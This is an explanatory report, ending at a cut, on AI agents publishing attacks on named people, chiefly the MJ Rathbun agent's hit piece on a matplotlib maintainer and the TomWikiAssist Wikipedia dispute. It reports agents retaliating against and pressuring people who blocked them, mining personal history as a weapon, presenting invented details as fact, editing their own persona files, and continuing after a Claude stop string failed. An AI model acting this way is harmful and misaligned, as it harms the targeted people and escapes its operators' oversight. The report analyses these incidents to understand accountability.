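# AI agents that publish attacks on real people

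## Agents that can publish, and the matplotlib case

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and connects to tools, such as a web browser, a command line, an email account or a blog, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. Operators, the people or organisations that set up and run agents, often let them use email and blog accounts unattended. An agent can then publish text that no person has read, including a hostile piece about a real, named person.

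The best-documented case dates from 11 February 2026, when an agent named MJ Rathbun published an article of about 1,100 words attacking Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Hours earlier, Shambaugh had rejected a change the agent proposed to the library's code. He described what followed in four posts on his blog, The Shamblog, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), and news outlets in several countries covered the story. Who decided on the article and who is responsible for it depend partly on how such an agent runs.

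### How an agent runs

A language model on its own only produces text, so an agent needs a second program to act on that text. This program sends the model a description of the task and a list of commands it may use. It then reads the model's reply, carries out any command in it, and sends back the result in the next message. This repeats until the task ends or somebody stops it.

Publishing needs no special step in this arrangement. MJ Rathbun's website was hosted on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and which can also turn stored pages into a public website. Rathbun's blog post *Two Hours of War* (2026) lists the agent's commands for adding a file, recording the change and sending it to GitHub. The surrounding program could run these just as it would run a search for a bug.

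The model retains nothing from one session to the next, so an agent's continuity depends on text files that the program loads each time. Some hold notes on past work. Another, the persona file, tells the agent who it is and how to behave. In OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, this file is called SOUL.md. The operator can write it by hand, but the agent can edit it too, and Shambaugh pointed out in the second part of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the standard version invites it to. If the operator doesn't check the file for a week, the agent may end up with different instructions from the ones they gave it.

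An agent also sits idle between messages unless something starts a new session. Operators solve this with scheduled tasks, usually through cron, a standard utility that runs programs at set times. The fourth part of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* includes a later message from MJ Rathbun's operator to Shambaugh's readers, saying they had told the agent to create such reminders for nearly everything and to manage them itself. The reminders covered checking for mentions of its account, looking for projects, proposing code and answering replies. The operator also told it to blog frequently, because reading a blog was more convenient than receiving messages, so the public blog that carried the attack served as the operator's progress report.

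OpenClaw was only a few months old. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a personal assistant for calendars, email summaries and reminders, according to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It was first called WhatsApp Relay, then Clawdbot. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for a change to avoid confusion. Steinberger picked Moltbot, because lobsters molt in order to grow, and changed it to OpenClaw a few days later. By the end of January 2026 more than 100,000 GitHub users had starred the project, according to Steinberger's announcement, which *OpenClaw (Formerly Moltbot)* (2026) reproduces. The software is free, runs on the user's own computer and works with both commercial and open models from different companies, so, as Shambaugh stressed, no single company can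 switch these agents off.

Moltbook, a social network for agents, became popular in the same weeks. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, agents post and comment there every few hours on subjects from automation tricks and security holes to consciousness. MJ Rathbun's operator connected the agent to Moltbook early on, so it was reading other agents' posts before it turned to matplotlib.

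### Pull requests and the people who read them

The operator had given MJ Rathbun the job of finding and fixing bugs in scientific software. Outsiders submit such fixes as pull requests. Anyone can copy a public project on GitHub, edit the copy, and ask the project's maintainers, who have authority over its code, to adopt the change. Each request has a public page showing the changed lines, and automatic tests usually run on the change. A maintainer then reads it, comments on it, and either merges it into the official version or closes the request. Many maintainers are volunteers working in their spare time.

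Language models have made pull requests much easier to write, but reading them takes about as much work as before. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop" (low-value machine-made submissions) or something similar. They found 1,786 up to the end of July 2026, spread over 76 projects. The monthly count stayed at five or below for about the first year, was 62 in January 2026 and peaked at 342 in May. Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786. The total understates the problem because many projects close such requests without labelling them, and it is unevenly distributed, with two projects supplying about 42% of the requests.

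Maintainers do accept many machine-written contributions, though. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot, and found that projects had merged 71% of them. The share was lowest, at 55%, for changes meant to make software run faster, which is the kind MJ Rathbun offered. Among 600 rejected requests that the researchers read, the most common pattern, at 38%, was that no person had meaningfully engaged with the request before it closed. The two studies are hard to compare, because one starts from maintainers' complaints and the other from everything five products submitted. Still, they suggest that maintainers don't reject a contribution just because a machine wrote it, and that human attention is in short supply.

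Matplotlib was under the same pressure. Shambaugh puts its downloads at around 130 million a month, and its maintainers had seen a surge of poor contributions from people pasting in the output of coding tools. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* asked anyone who used generative AI to fully understand their changes and be able to explain them. Shambaugh describes this policy as a requirement for a human in the loop. An agent working alone cannot meet it, however good its code, because there is no person to explain the changes. The *Policy on generative AI* of silx, another scientific project, explicitly forbids agents to submit pull requests fully autonomously. It also bars AI from issues tagged as easy, since "the value of solving those is for a human to learn by doing".

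### The rejected speed-up

The agent's GitHub account, crabby-rathbun, was created in late January 2026. Its profile had a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, a common sign of an OpenClaw agent. A reader commenting on the third part of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* traced the profile picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, a Smithsonian zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943.

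On 10 February the agent took up issue 31130 in matplotlib's list of open tasks. Shambaugh had noticed that the library could run slightly faster if it joined columns of numbers in a different way. He measured the gain, described the solution and left the edit for somebody else, though by his account the write-up took longer than the change would have. The issue carried the label "Good first issue", which projects use for simple tasks that let a newcomer learn how contributing works.

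The edit is a small change to how matplotlib combines two lists, such as horizontal and vertical positions, into a two-column table. The original function, `column_stack`, interleaves the lists in memory, one number from each in turn. The replacement, `vstack` followed by a transpose, copies each list in one piece, which is faster, and then swaps the rows and columns without moving the data in memory. The agent reported that the time for the operation fell from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, a reduction of 36%, or a little over seven millionths of a second per call.

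The two methods give the same result only when the inputs have matching dimensions, and the agent ran into this straight away. Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026) describes how a script replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files, and the project's automatic tests failed almost at once. The agent then cut the change back to nine replacements in four files, and the tests passed. (The agent's later post instead lists three places in three files.) The first post is not aggressive. Its lessons are that mechanical replacements are dangerous and that one should test before submitting, and its first next step is to wait for a review.

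Shambaugh closed the request, number 31132, without a technical review. In his comment, he pointed to the agent's website, which identified it as an OpenClaw agent, and explained that "this issue is intended for human contributors". The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) dates the closure to Tuesday 10 February. *WTF*, Mossdorf's report for the German technology site heise, dates it to Wednesday 11 February. Time zones may explain the difference.

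### What the article alleged

The agent published the article on its website, dated 11 February, under the title "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent put the time from submission to public dispute at two hours, although a post from the day before suggests it took longer. The agent also linked to the article in a comment on the closed pull request, where it told Shambaugh to judge the code and not the coder, and said that his prejudice was hurting matplotlib.

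The agent mainly accused Shambaugh of prejudice, claiming that he had closed the request purely because of who submitted it and calling this discrimination. It also accused him of hypocrisy. It had searched his GitHub record and found at least seven merged contributions of the same kind, one of which gave a 25% speed-up, compared with 36% for its own. It alleged that he was insecure, felt threatened by a machine that could do his work, and was protecting his own small domain. Shambaugh says the agent also searched the wider internet for personal information about him and used it to argue that he was better than this, and that the article presented invented details as fact.

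Anyone could check some of the agent's claims. Shambaugh did close the request without reviewing the code, he did give the agent's nature as the reason, and he does contribute performance improvements. The claims about his feelings have no such support, since the agent had only a closing comment of a few lines and a list of his past contributions. How the law treats these different kinds of claims is a separate question.

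The article left out the reason for the rule, which Shambaugh gave in his second post. The maintainers write up beginners' tasks so that people new to programming can make a real contribution at low stakes, with someone to help them, and so that some of them stay. An agent that closes the task in an evening gains nothing lasting from it and takes the opportunity away from a person. The general policy on AI was also meant to spare volunteers some of the reviewing. The comparison of 25% with 36% therefore matters little, because the maintainers weren't basing their decision on the speed of the code.

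After further discussion, the maintainers judged the speed-up too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine to be worth having, so they would not have merged the change from anyone. A reader of Shambaugh's blog thought this weakened his position, because an unsound task would have wasted a human beginner's time too, and a rejection on technical grounds would have avoided the quarrel. Another reader replied that a human would at least have learned something from the review. The first reader has a point about the task, which the maintainers had evidently not examined fully before offering it. But this does not count against the rule, which they had made before they knew how the speed-up would turn out.

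The agent's second post of 11 February, *Two Hours of War*, is odder than the article itself because it treats the attack as completed work. Like the previous day's post, it has sections on what the agent did, what it learned and which obstacles it met. Under the heading "Counterattack", the agent recorded that it had written a "scathing" post, published it, linked to it from the closed request and made it "a permanent public record". A note above one group of search commands reads "Research the target". The agent listed among its lessons that a contributor's history can serve as a weapon and that one should fight back. One obstacle was a wrong web address in the first version of the comment, which the agent had to delete and repost. It planned to watch whether Shambaugh responded, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents to build a case for the rights of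 AI contributors.

The post is better evidence of the steps the agent took than of its reasons for them. Other people saw traces of several steps: the closed request, the comment and the article itself. The list is weaker evidence of the agent's motives, because a model produces such a summary in the same way as any other text, and summaries in this format usually include lessons and next steps.

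### Apology, operator and shutdown

The other maintainers reacted in the thread. Jody Klymak remarked, with some irony, that AI agents were now doing personal takedowns, and Tim Hoffmann urged the agent to behave and try to understand the project's policy. In a long reply to the agent, Shambaugh offered it grace because norms between people and agents were still forming, but told it that a public accusation of prejudice was "a wholly inappropriate response" to a closed pull request.

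The agent then apologized in *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026), a copy of which is on Longterm Wiki. The Register dates the apology to Wednesday 11 February, and Mossdorf dates it to a day after the article. The agent called its earlier response "personal and unfair" and acknowledged that maintainers set limits for good reasons, such as review burden, community goals and trust. It said the right response to a decision that seems wrong is to ask for clarification, and it promised to read projects' policies before contributing.

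It is less clear whether the apology changed anything for readers who came across the original article. The Register reported that an unknown person had taken the article down and that a stored copy was still available on GitHub. Mossdorf found the article still online. Shambaugh, writing later that month, took the fact that it was still up after the apology as a sign that no operator was watching.

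The agent kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about that work in the days after the article appeared. Shambaugh collected the account's public activity using a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had worked out. He found 59 continuous hours of activity, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with actions at regular intervals day and night. The article appeared eight hours into that stretch. On 12 February, the programmer Simon Willison linked to Shambaugh's first post under the same title and observed that the agent seemed to be "still running riot" across open-source projects (Willison, 2026). He also noted that some readers doubted how autonomous it was, and later evidence narrowed that dispute but did not end it.

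Shambaugh published his first account on 12 February and asked the operator to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. The story spread quickly. The news site Ars Technica ran an article about it containing AI-generated quotations that Shambaugh had never written, then retracted it. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw across the internet sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. His estimate is an impression rather than a count, but it is at least plausible, because those readers had seen only the agent's side.

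Six days after the article, the operator came forward in a post, still anonymously. Feedbagel's *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun* excerpts the post, which opens by assuring readers that a human is typing. The operator called the project "a kind of social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported the same explanation.

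The operator said that OpenClaw ran on an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept the agent away from their personal files, and that the agent had its own accounts. They said they switched between several models from several providers, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing. They mostly sent it messages of five to ten words, and when it reported a comment on one of its requests, they usually told it to answer without asking them. The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before it was published, and said that when the agent reported negative feedback, their only response was to tell it "you should act more professional". They also released what they presented as the agent's persona file, which is brash in tone but contains no instruction to attack anyone. They did not explain why they kept the agent running for six more days.

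No outsider has been able to verify this version of events, and its author had an obvious interest in appearing uninvolved. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the agent's account up as a public record. The agent posted a description of its own configuration, titled "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out", and its GitHub account then became inactive.

Matplotlib later rewrote its rules. The June 2026 version, in its *Contributing guide*, lists acceptable uses of AI, such as understanding existing code or proofreading a comment, and unacceptable ones, including bots and agents that interact directly with the project. A maintainer who closes an agent's pull request therefore no longer has to argue that the task was meant for beginners.

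### How many cases there are

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI systems, lists the affair as Incident 1373, dated 11 February 2026. In the entry, the agent "allegedly" published the piece, and its operator and underlying model are unidentified. Four of the six supporting reports are Shambaugh's own blog posts, and the other two are The Register's article and Ars Technica's retraction notice. A separate entry, Incident 1392, covers the invented quotations. The standard public record of the best-known case therefore consists largely of the target's testimony. Shambaugh has been careful, publishing the activity data and setting out explanations that compete with his own, but most targets would have neither the time nor the technical knowledge to do the same.

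Shambaugh knew of no earlier incident of this type. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, told The Register that he had dealt with AI-generated bug reports for two years. Submitters nearly always argued back when he dismissed a report, but he could not recall a personal attack. He believed these submitters were humans forwarding AI output, so his experience is little evidence of how agents behave on their own. The nearest precedent that Willison could offer was from December 2025, when agents from a project called AI Village sent prominent open-source figures unwanted messages as "acts of kindness". The messages wasted people's time but did not accuse anyone of anything.

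The larger data sets do not fill the gap. Raskin and colleagues found that 4.1% of the authors in their sample, roughly 70 cases, protested when a maintainer flagged or closed their request. They counted polite questions, denials that AI was involved, requests to reopen and outbursts at maintainers as protests, without giving separate figures for each. They also looked only at the request pages, so they would have missed an article on an agent's own blog unless someone linked to it there.

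On 14 November 2026, nine months after the article about Shambaugh, the researcher J. Nathan Matias asked on Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by agents. He expected such harassment, both directed and unintentional, to become more common (Matias, 2026). Without such a collection, there is no sound estimate of how often agents publish attacks on people. Shambaugh's case became known because he recognised what had happened within hours and had a blog on which to answer. An attack on someone who never noticed it, or who took the author for an angry human, would probably not be recorded.

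## How much of the post was the agent's own doing

MJ Rathbun's operator denies ordering the article about Shambaugh. Shambaugh mostly believes this, but many readers don't. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "autonomous", which people use both for an agent that runs unsupervised and for one that picks its own targets. An agent can run unsupervised for days while still carrying out an order its operator gave at the start.

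### A scale of autonomy

An agent's role in a post is easier to judge when split into five questions: who chose the target, wrote the text, approved it, published it, and left it online. The more of these answers are "the agent" or "nobody", the more autonomous the post is. Most explanations of the matplotlib post fall into one of four types.

| Type | Chose the target | Wrote the text | Approved it | Published it | Left it online |
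|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human posing as an agent | The human | The human, perhaps with a chatbot | The human | The human | The human |
| An attack the operator ordered | The operator | The agent | The operator | The agent | The operator |
| An attack the operator permitted by neglect | The agent | The agent | Nobody | The agent | The operator, by not looking |
| An attack nobody foresaw | The agent | The agent | Nobody | The agent | Nobody, until someone notices |

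Neglect and an unforeseen attack look almost the same in the table because they differ mainly in what the operator could have expected. An operator who writes a combative persona file, gives the agent a blog and stops reading it has permitted an attack by neglect, even if they never imagined one. An attack should count as unforeseen only if the instructions were harmless and the supervision was reasonable. Real cases will often fall between the two.

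How much of the post is the agent's own doing can also change after publication. The operator says they heard about the negative feedback after the agent had linked to the article. From then on, the article staying up was partly the operator's doing, regardless of who had started it.

### The forensic evidence

The evidence is strongest against the idea that a human was posing as the agent. The Shamblog treats the account's 59 hours of unbroken activity as good evidence that an agent was acting autonomously. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day, which might have hinted at the operator's time zone. But the agent was often replying to other people, so he thought the plot mainly showed when American users were awake.

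The texts also suggest that the agent wrote the posts itself. It published posts of about 1,000 words back to back, with broad research and invented facts, which Shambaugh judged too fast for a person working by hand. He also found the usual marks of machine writing: many dashes, bold type, short lead-in questions and an unvarying level of seriousness. The operator's later statement, by contrast, rambles and has spelling mistakes. Its apostrophes are curly, while those in the agent's posts are straight, so Shambaugh suspects that the operator wrote the statement in a word processor and pasted it in.

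This evidence shows that a model wrote the article and that an agent was running at the time, but not whose idea the article was. A person who asked a chatbot for an attack would get one just as quickly, with the same dashes. An operator could also have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours, a possibility Shambaugh himself lists.

There is little evidence of the operator's instructions except testimony. The operator's examples of their short messages include "any blog updates?" and "respond how you want". The shortness of the messages is weak evidence of innocence, since an order to attack someone can also be short. In the denial, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but this appears between two statements of what they had not done, so a missing "not" is by far the most likely explanation.

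The agent's testimony is no more reliable. In a GitHub comment, it said its operator had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments, but only after the matplotlib incident. But it also claimed in that comment that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance, and Shambaugh advised readers not to rely much on the comment. The agent and the operator also published copies of the persona file that match, except that the agent's lacks the last several lines. The match adds little evidence, because the operator controlled the system that both copies came from.

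No outsider has seen the logs of what the operator sent and what the model replied. The public record covers only what the agent did on GitHub.

### Shambaugh's odds and the sceptics

After the operator came forward, The Shamblog put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the article without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent.

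Shambaugh does not divide the 75% between neglect and an unforeseen attack. Within it, either the operator wrote the combative persona file more or less as published, or the agent made it combative through repeated edits. Some lines look human, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", while others resemble a model's style. The operator says they don't know when "Don't stand down" was added. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator supplied several lines, the agent added or changed others, and the operator loosely monitored the result. A dated history of the file would help settle this. Shambaugh had asked for one before the operator came forward, but the operator released only one version.

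Shambaugh's view that the attack was more likely autonomous than directed depends on judgements about motive. In its favour, the agent apologized and attacked nobody else, which is odd behaviour for a troll. There was also little reason to expect the article to attract wide attention, and the operator did eventually come forward. Against it, the operator waited six days, stayed anonymous and gave what Shambaugh calls a half-hearted apology, and the excitement around OpenClaw gave people a reason to stage such an incident. Somebody also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story becoming popular on the forum Hacker News, though Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists. None of these points is strong, because a troll might well apologize once the joke had gone badly, and an embarrassed but innocent operator might well hide for a week.

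Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that "we don't know it is 'autonomous' unless we see the prompt". He is right that the activity data doesn't include the prompt. But he also said there was no evidence of an unsupervised agent, which is too strong, because the activity data is some evidence of one.

Évelyne, a reader of Shambaugh's blog, suggested that the operator had been role-playing through the agent, because she found the article too different in tone from the agent's other posts. In her theory, the operator identified with the character, took its rejection personally and prompted the reply. The tone did change, since the agent's post from the day before was a mild account of failed tests. But the rejection came between the two posts, and an agent with instructions in its persona file not to back down might have changed tone then on its own. The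 public evidence can't rule out her theory.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of each explanation. Each explanation's starting probability is multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true, and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of the real probabilities.

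| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of 59 hours' activity if true | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human impostor | 30% | 2% | 0.006 | 1% |
| Directed agent | 35% | 80% | 0.280 | 47% |
| Autonomous agent | 35% | 90% | 0.315 | 52% |

The impostor explanation becomes very unlikely, because a person would have needed to sleep. The other two explanations started out equally likely and remain almost so, because an agent works through the night whether or not somebody has told it whom to attack. Someone starting from these numbers would need other evidence to get most of the way to Shambaugh's ratio of almost four to one. The operator's denial is weak evidence, since an operator who had ordered the attack would probably deny it too.

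The full session transcript would distinguish these explanations. It would contain everything the surrounding program sent to the model between the closing of the pull request and the publication of the article, including any messages from the operator. Suppose an authentic transcript contained no instruction to attack. That might be 99% likely if the agent acted autonomously and 5% likely if the operator directed it, since the operator could have given the order another way. If it is also 5% likely under the impostor explanation, the revised probabilities are about 96% for the autonomous agent and 4% for the directed one. A transcript containing the order would be even stronger evidence that the operator directed the attack.

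The transcript would have to be hard to forge, and a text file from the operator's own machine is easy to edit. Model providers receive each prompt, so they may hold more reliable copies. But this operator split the work among several providers, so each would have only part of the transcript.

### TomWikiAssist

In March 2026 another agent wrote about people who had blocked it, and this time reporters knew its operator's name and could question them. The agent, Tom, ran on OpenClaw with one of Anthropic's Claude models and edited Wikipedia as TomWikiAssist. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the fullest account. On 6 March, volunteers flagged one of the agent's new articles as machine-written, and it then declared on its user page that it was an AI. In *Being Flagged* (tom-assistant, 2026), posted the next day, it conceded that the editor who had warned it was right and that it should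 have disclosed sooner that it was an AI. Another editor blocked the account for running an unapproved bot.

The quarrel began some days later, when the editor who had blocked the agent asked what it was for. The agent replied at length and volunteered the full name of its alleged operator. An editor then posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude models and makes them stop. The string had stopped the agent the first time, but now it failed. The agent responded with what amounted to a formal conduct complaint. It cited Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks, and asked an uninvolved editor to take the matter further. Wikipedia then removed the agent's access to its own talk page, the last place where it could write.

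On 12 March the agent published a blog post about the dispute, *The Interrogation* (tom-assistant, 2026). The agent accepted the block as fair but objected to the questions about who ran it, and named two editors by their usernames. As The Wikipedian pointed out, the post left out the conduct complaint. It is much milder than the article about Shambaugh. The post also includes the agent's answer to an editor who had asked whether its operator told it to edit Wikipedia. The agent said that the operator had set a general direction, that it had chosen the articles itself, and that the operator had not reviewed the edits before they went live.

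For the blog posts, as opposed to the encyclopedia edits, the best evidence comes from the agent's operator, Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial software company Covexent. 404 Media broke the story in *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports that Jacobs told 404 Media he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its Wikipedia experience. ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026), which relays the same reporting, adds that he had asked the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting and had stopped watching closely after the first few.

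Gizmodo concluded that the agent was performing "at the behest of its owner", which goes further than Jacobs's admission that he may have suggested a subject. None of his reported remarks show that he told the agent to criticise particular editors, or that he read the posts before they appeared. He had an opportunity to read them if the agent followed the rule on its own blog, *Tom's Notes*, where tom-assistant states that every post waits in drafts for at least 24 to 48 hours. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that the agent did wait 48 hours, but a delay only adds approval if a person reads the draft during it.

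Jacobs may also have been paying more attention than this suggests. The editor who had posted the stop string searched the project's GitHub history and, according to The Wikipedian, found that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. If Jacobs made that change himself, he was following the dispute while it happened, but an agent with access to its own code could also have made it.

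Tom's posts therefore fall between an attack the operator ordered and one the operator allowed through neglect. Perhaps the operator supplied the subject and the agent supplied the rest. The same could be true of the matplotlib post. If the operator asked one of their routine questions about blog updates shortly after the rejection, that could have prompted the article about Shambaugh, and the operator could honestly deny having directed it. Jacobs's "might have" also suggests that a cooperative operator may not remember exactly what they typed some weeks earlier.

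### Measuring human influence on Moltbook

Sceptics often point to Moltbook, where much of the apparently spontaneous behaviour had people behind it. Ning Li of Tsinghua University tried to measure how much in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which analysed 91,792 posts from the network's first ten days, in a data set covering 22,020 agents.

Li's method uses the timing of an agent's posts. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more on Moltbook, and may then post. A person can prompt an agent at any moment, which should make the gaps between its posts less regular. Li measured how irregular the gaps were with the coefficient of variation, which is their standard deviation divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a value of about 0.2, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, which have the same average, give a value well above 1. Li treated values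 below 0.5 as autonomous, values above 1 as human-influenced, and values in between as ambiguous.

Li classified only the 7,807 of 22,020 agents that had posted at least three times, and judged 36.8% of them human-influenced, 26.5% autonomous and the rest in between. A second version, released five days later, covered 55,932 agents and required at least five posts. Of the 9,838 agents that qualified, Li judged 54.8% human-influenced and 15.3% autonomous. Shambaugh's post cites an estimate of 54% from this research and describes it as activity from humans masquerading as bots, but the figure is the share of irregular posters among the 18% of agents that had posted often enough to classify.

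The jump from 36.8% to 54.8% in five days shows how much the result depends on the sample and the rules. Li attributes it partly to the longer period and partly to leaving comments out of the timing. A more basic problem is that the method may mistake an outage for human influence. A security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours in the middle of the study (though the start and end times in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart). If an agent posted exactly every four hours except for one 44-hour gap among 19 normal ones, its coefficient of variation would be about 1.45, and the method would label it human-influenced. Li's description of the calculation in the first version mentions no correction for this.

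Li uses the same shutdown to check the method. All agents had to log in again afterwards, and 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours had irregular timing, which Li takes to mean that operators at their keyboards returned first. Elsewhere in the second version, however, Li contradicts this by attributing a rise in regular posting after the restart to scheduled agents returning before the humans did. Li also found no link in the second version between timing and either promotional content or the type of account that owned the agent, after finding weak links in the first. Li acknowledges having no posts of known origin to test the method against.

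The study supports the conclusion that many Moltbook agents didn't post at regular intervals, and human prompting is one likely reason. It also gives some reason to start out sceptical that sensational posts are an agent's own doing, because none of the six sensational themes that Li traced, including a mock religion and hostility to humans, began with an account that was clearly regular. Anyone with an agent's access key could also post in its name. But the timing of posts doesn't reveal whether a person asked for anything in a particular post, or what they asked for. An agent with a standing order to hit back at critics could post every four hours and look autonomous. Applying the method to MJ Rathbun would raise the same difficulty as the 59 hours did in the worked example.

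### When the degree of autonomy matters

Shambaugh argues that exactly how the article came about doesn't matter much, because in any case it shows that personalized harassment is now "cheap to produce, hard to trace, and effective". He is right for several purposes. The target faces the same accusations and readers, and a maintainer can close the request or a host can consider a complaint without knowing whose idea the article was. A Wikipedia editor, quoted by The Wikipedian, saw "no meaningful difference in how we proceed" between a real agent and a human pretending to be one.

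He also argues that if an agent can drift into such an attack by accident, somebody could easily produce one on purpose. This seems correct, but a directed attack would show only that agents can carry out harassment, not whether they start it unprompted. Shambaugh describes the affair as a first-of-its-kind case of "misaligned AI behavior in the wild". If the operator ordered the article, that description needs changing, because the agent was doing what its operator wanted, and the model's failure would be complying with a harmful request.

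The degree of autonomy also affects how many attacks to expect. The number of ordered attacks depends on how many people want to harm someone and know how to use an agent, while attacks that nobody ordered can increase without anyone becoming more malicious, as more agents with access to a blog get into disputes. Requiring a person to approve each post would stop many attacks that come from neglect, but it would not stop an operator who wants the attack. A way of tracing agents to their operators might deter that operator.

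Blame is the hardest of these to settle. On Hacker News, wtallis and joshstrange both argued that using automation should not reduce anyone's responsibility, and joshstrange put all the blame on the human behind the agent, whether that person had ordered the post or merely let the agent run unchecked. That may be right about who is at fault, but the fault is not necessarily equally serious in both cases. Most people judge someone who orders an attack more harshly than someone who carelessly allows one, and the law often makes a similar distinction.

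## Retaliation, criticism, pressure and blackmail

Writers disagreed about what kind of act the matplotlib post was, as well as about whose idea it was. PC Gamer's *a human software engineer rejected an ai agents code change request* said the agent retaliated with an angry blog. Shambaugh described the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, and warned of blackmail. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a report on how AI agents misbehave in simulations, mentions the case as a real-world warning sign and says that the agent published the post "to coerce him into reversing the decision". Retaliation punishes someone for a decision they have already made, coercion tries to change the decision, and blackmail threatens harm that the blackmailer has not yet done.

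### A definition without feelings

Retaliation has a workable definition that refers only to behaviour. It has four conditions:

1. A person obstructs the agent's task.
2. The agent then acts against that person.
3. The act imposes a cost on them.
4. The act would not have happened without the obstruction.

The obstruction can be proper, as when a maintainer enforces a project's rules. The second condition excludes harm that is only a side effect. For example, an agent that responds to a rejection by sending the project 50 more pull requests wastes the maintainer's time, and it might not have sent them without the rejection, but it is pursuing its task clumsily rather than acting against anyone.

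Several other acts can follow a rejection, and some of them are perfectly acceptable.

| Act | What an agent might do after a maintainer closes its request | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair criticism | Write that the maintainer closed the request without testing the code | It concerns the decision and rests on facts that readers can check |
| Protest | Argue that projects should accept code from agents | It objects to a rule or to how people apply it |
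| Formal complaint | Ask the other maintainers to review the closure | It goes to people who can hear both sides and put things right |
| Whistleblowing | Report that the maintainer takes bribes to merge code | It exposes serious wrongdoing, which would deserve reporting even without the closure |
| Pressure | Criticise the maintainer daily until they reopen the request | It is meant to change the decision |
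| Blackmail | Threaten to reveal an embarrassing secret unless they merge the code | The harm is conditional, and the agent is still holding it back |
| Retaliation | Reveal the secret because they closed the request | The cost follows from the obstruction, even if nothing can change any more |

One post can fall into several of these categories. Pressure and retaliation are especially hard to separate, because a punishment for one decision can also influence the next.

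### The matplotlib post

The post meets the first three conditions fairly clearly. After Shambaugh closed the request, the agent published an article with his name in the title and speculated in it about his insecurity. In its own summary of the day, the agent called the article a "takedown". The harm to Shambaugh is harder to measure, but about a quarter of the comments he saw supported the agent, and anyone searching for his name might find the accusations.

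The fourth condition is very likely met too. The article opens with the closed request, and the agent's post from the day before attacked nobody. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently, so it would probably have published something that day even if the request had stayed open, but it is hard to see why it would have written about Shambaugh.

Some evidence suggests that Rathbun meant to punish Shambaugh. It called its post a counterattack and valued blog posts as "permanent documentation of bad behavior". A permanent record is poor leverage, because the target gains nothing by giving in. Other evidence suggests that Rathbun meant to pressure him. It linked to the post where Shambaugh would see it, and planned to watch whether he "doubles down". It also ended the post by asking readers whether people like Shambaugh should decide who gets to contribute.

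A reader of The Shamblog, snickerbockers, offered a simpler explanation. Shambaugh had cited the agent's website when he closed the request, so the agent treated the website as the problem and tried to solve it with a new post there. This would explain why the agent responded on its blog. But the post didn't address Shambaugh's objection that the contributor wasn't human. An agent trying only to get its code merged also had little reason to call the reviewer insecure.

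The post therefore looks like both retaliation and pressure. Lynch and colleagues may be right that its purpose was coercion, but they state this more confidently than the public evidence allows. The case also does not fit neatly into the two categories they use for their experiments. In "harmful compliance", a model carries out a user's harmful request. In "agentic misalignment", it pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions. If the operator ordered the post, it was harmful compliance. If nobody ordered it, it may not have been agentic misalignment, because it is unclear whether the agent defied any instruction.

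The matplotlib agent's article was not blackmail. The agent published it without first threatening to, and there is no record of it offering to remove the article in exchange for a merge. Shambaugh compared the incident to blackmail mainly to warn about what could come next. He asked what an agent could have made him do if it had found something damaging, and how many people would send $10,000 to keep an affair secret, or even to stop a false accusation. An agent that can research a person and write persuasively about them has much of what a blackmailer needs. Models have attempted blackmail in laboratory tests, but the matplotlib case adds little evidence that agents will do it outside the laboratory.

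### Protest on Wikipedia

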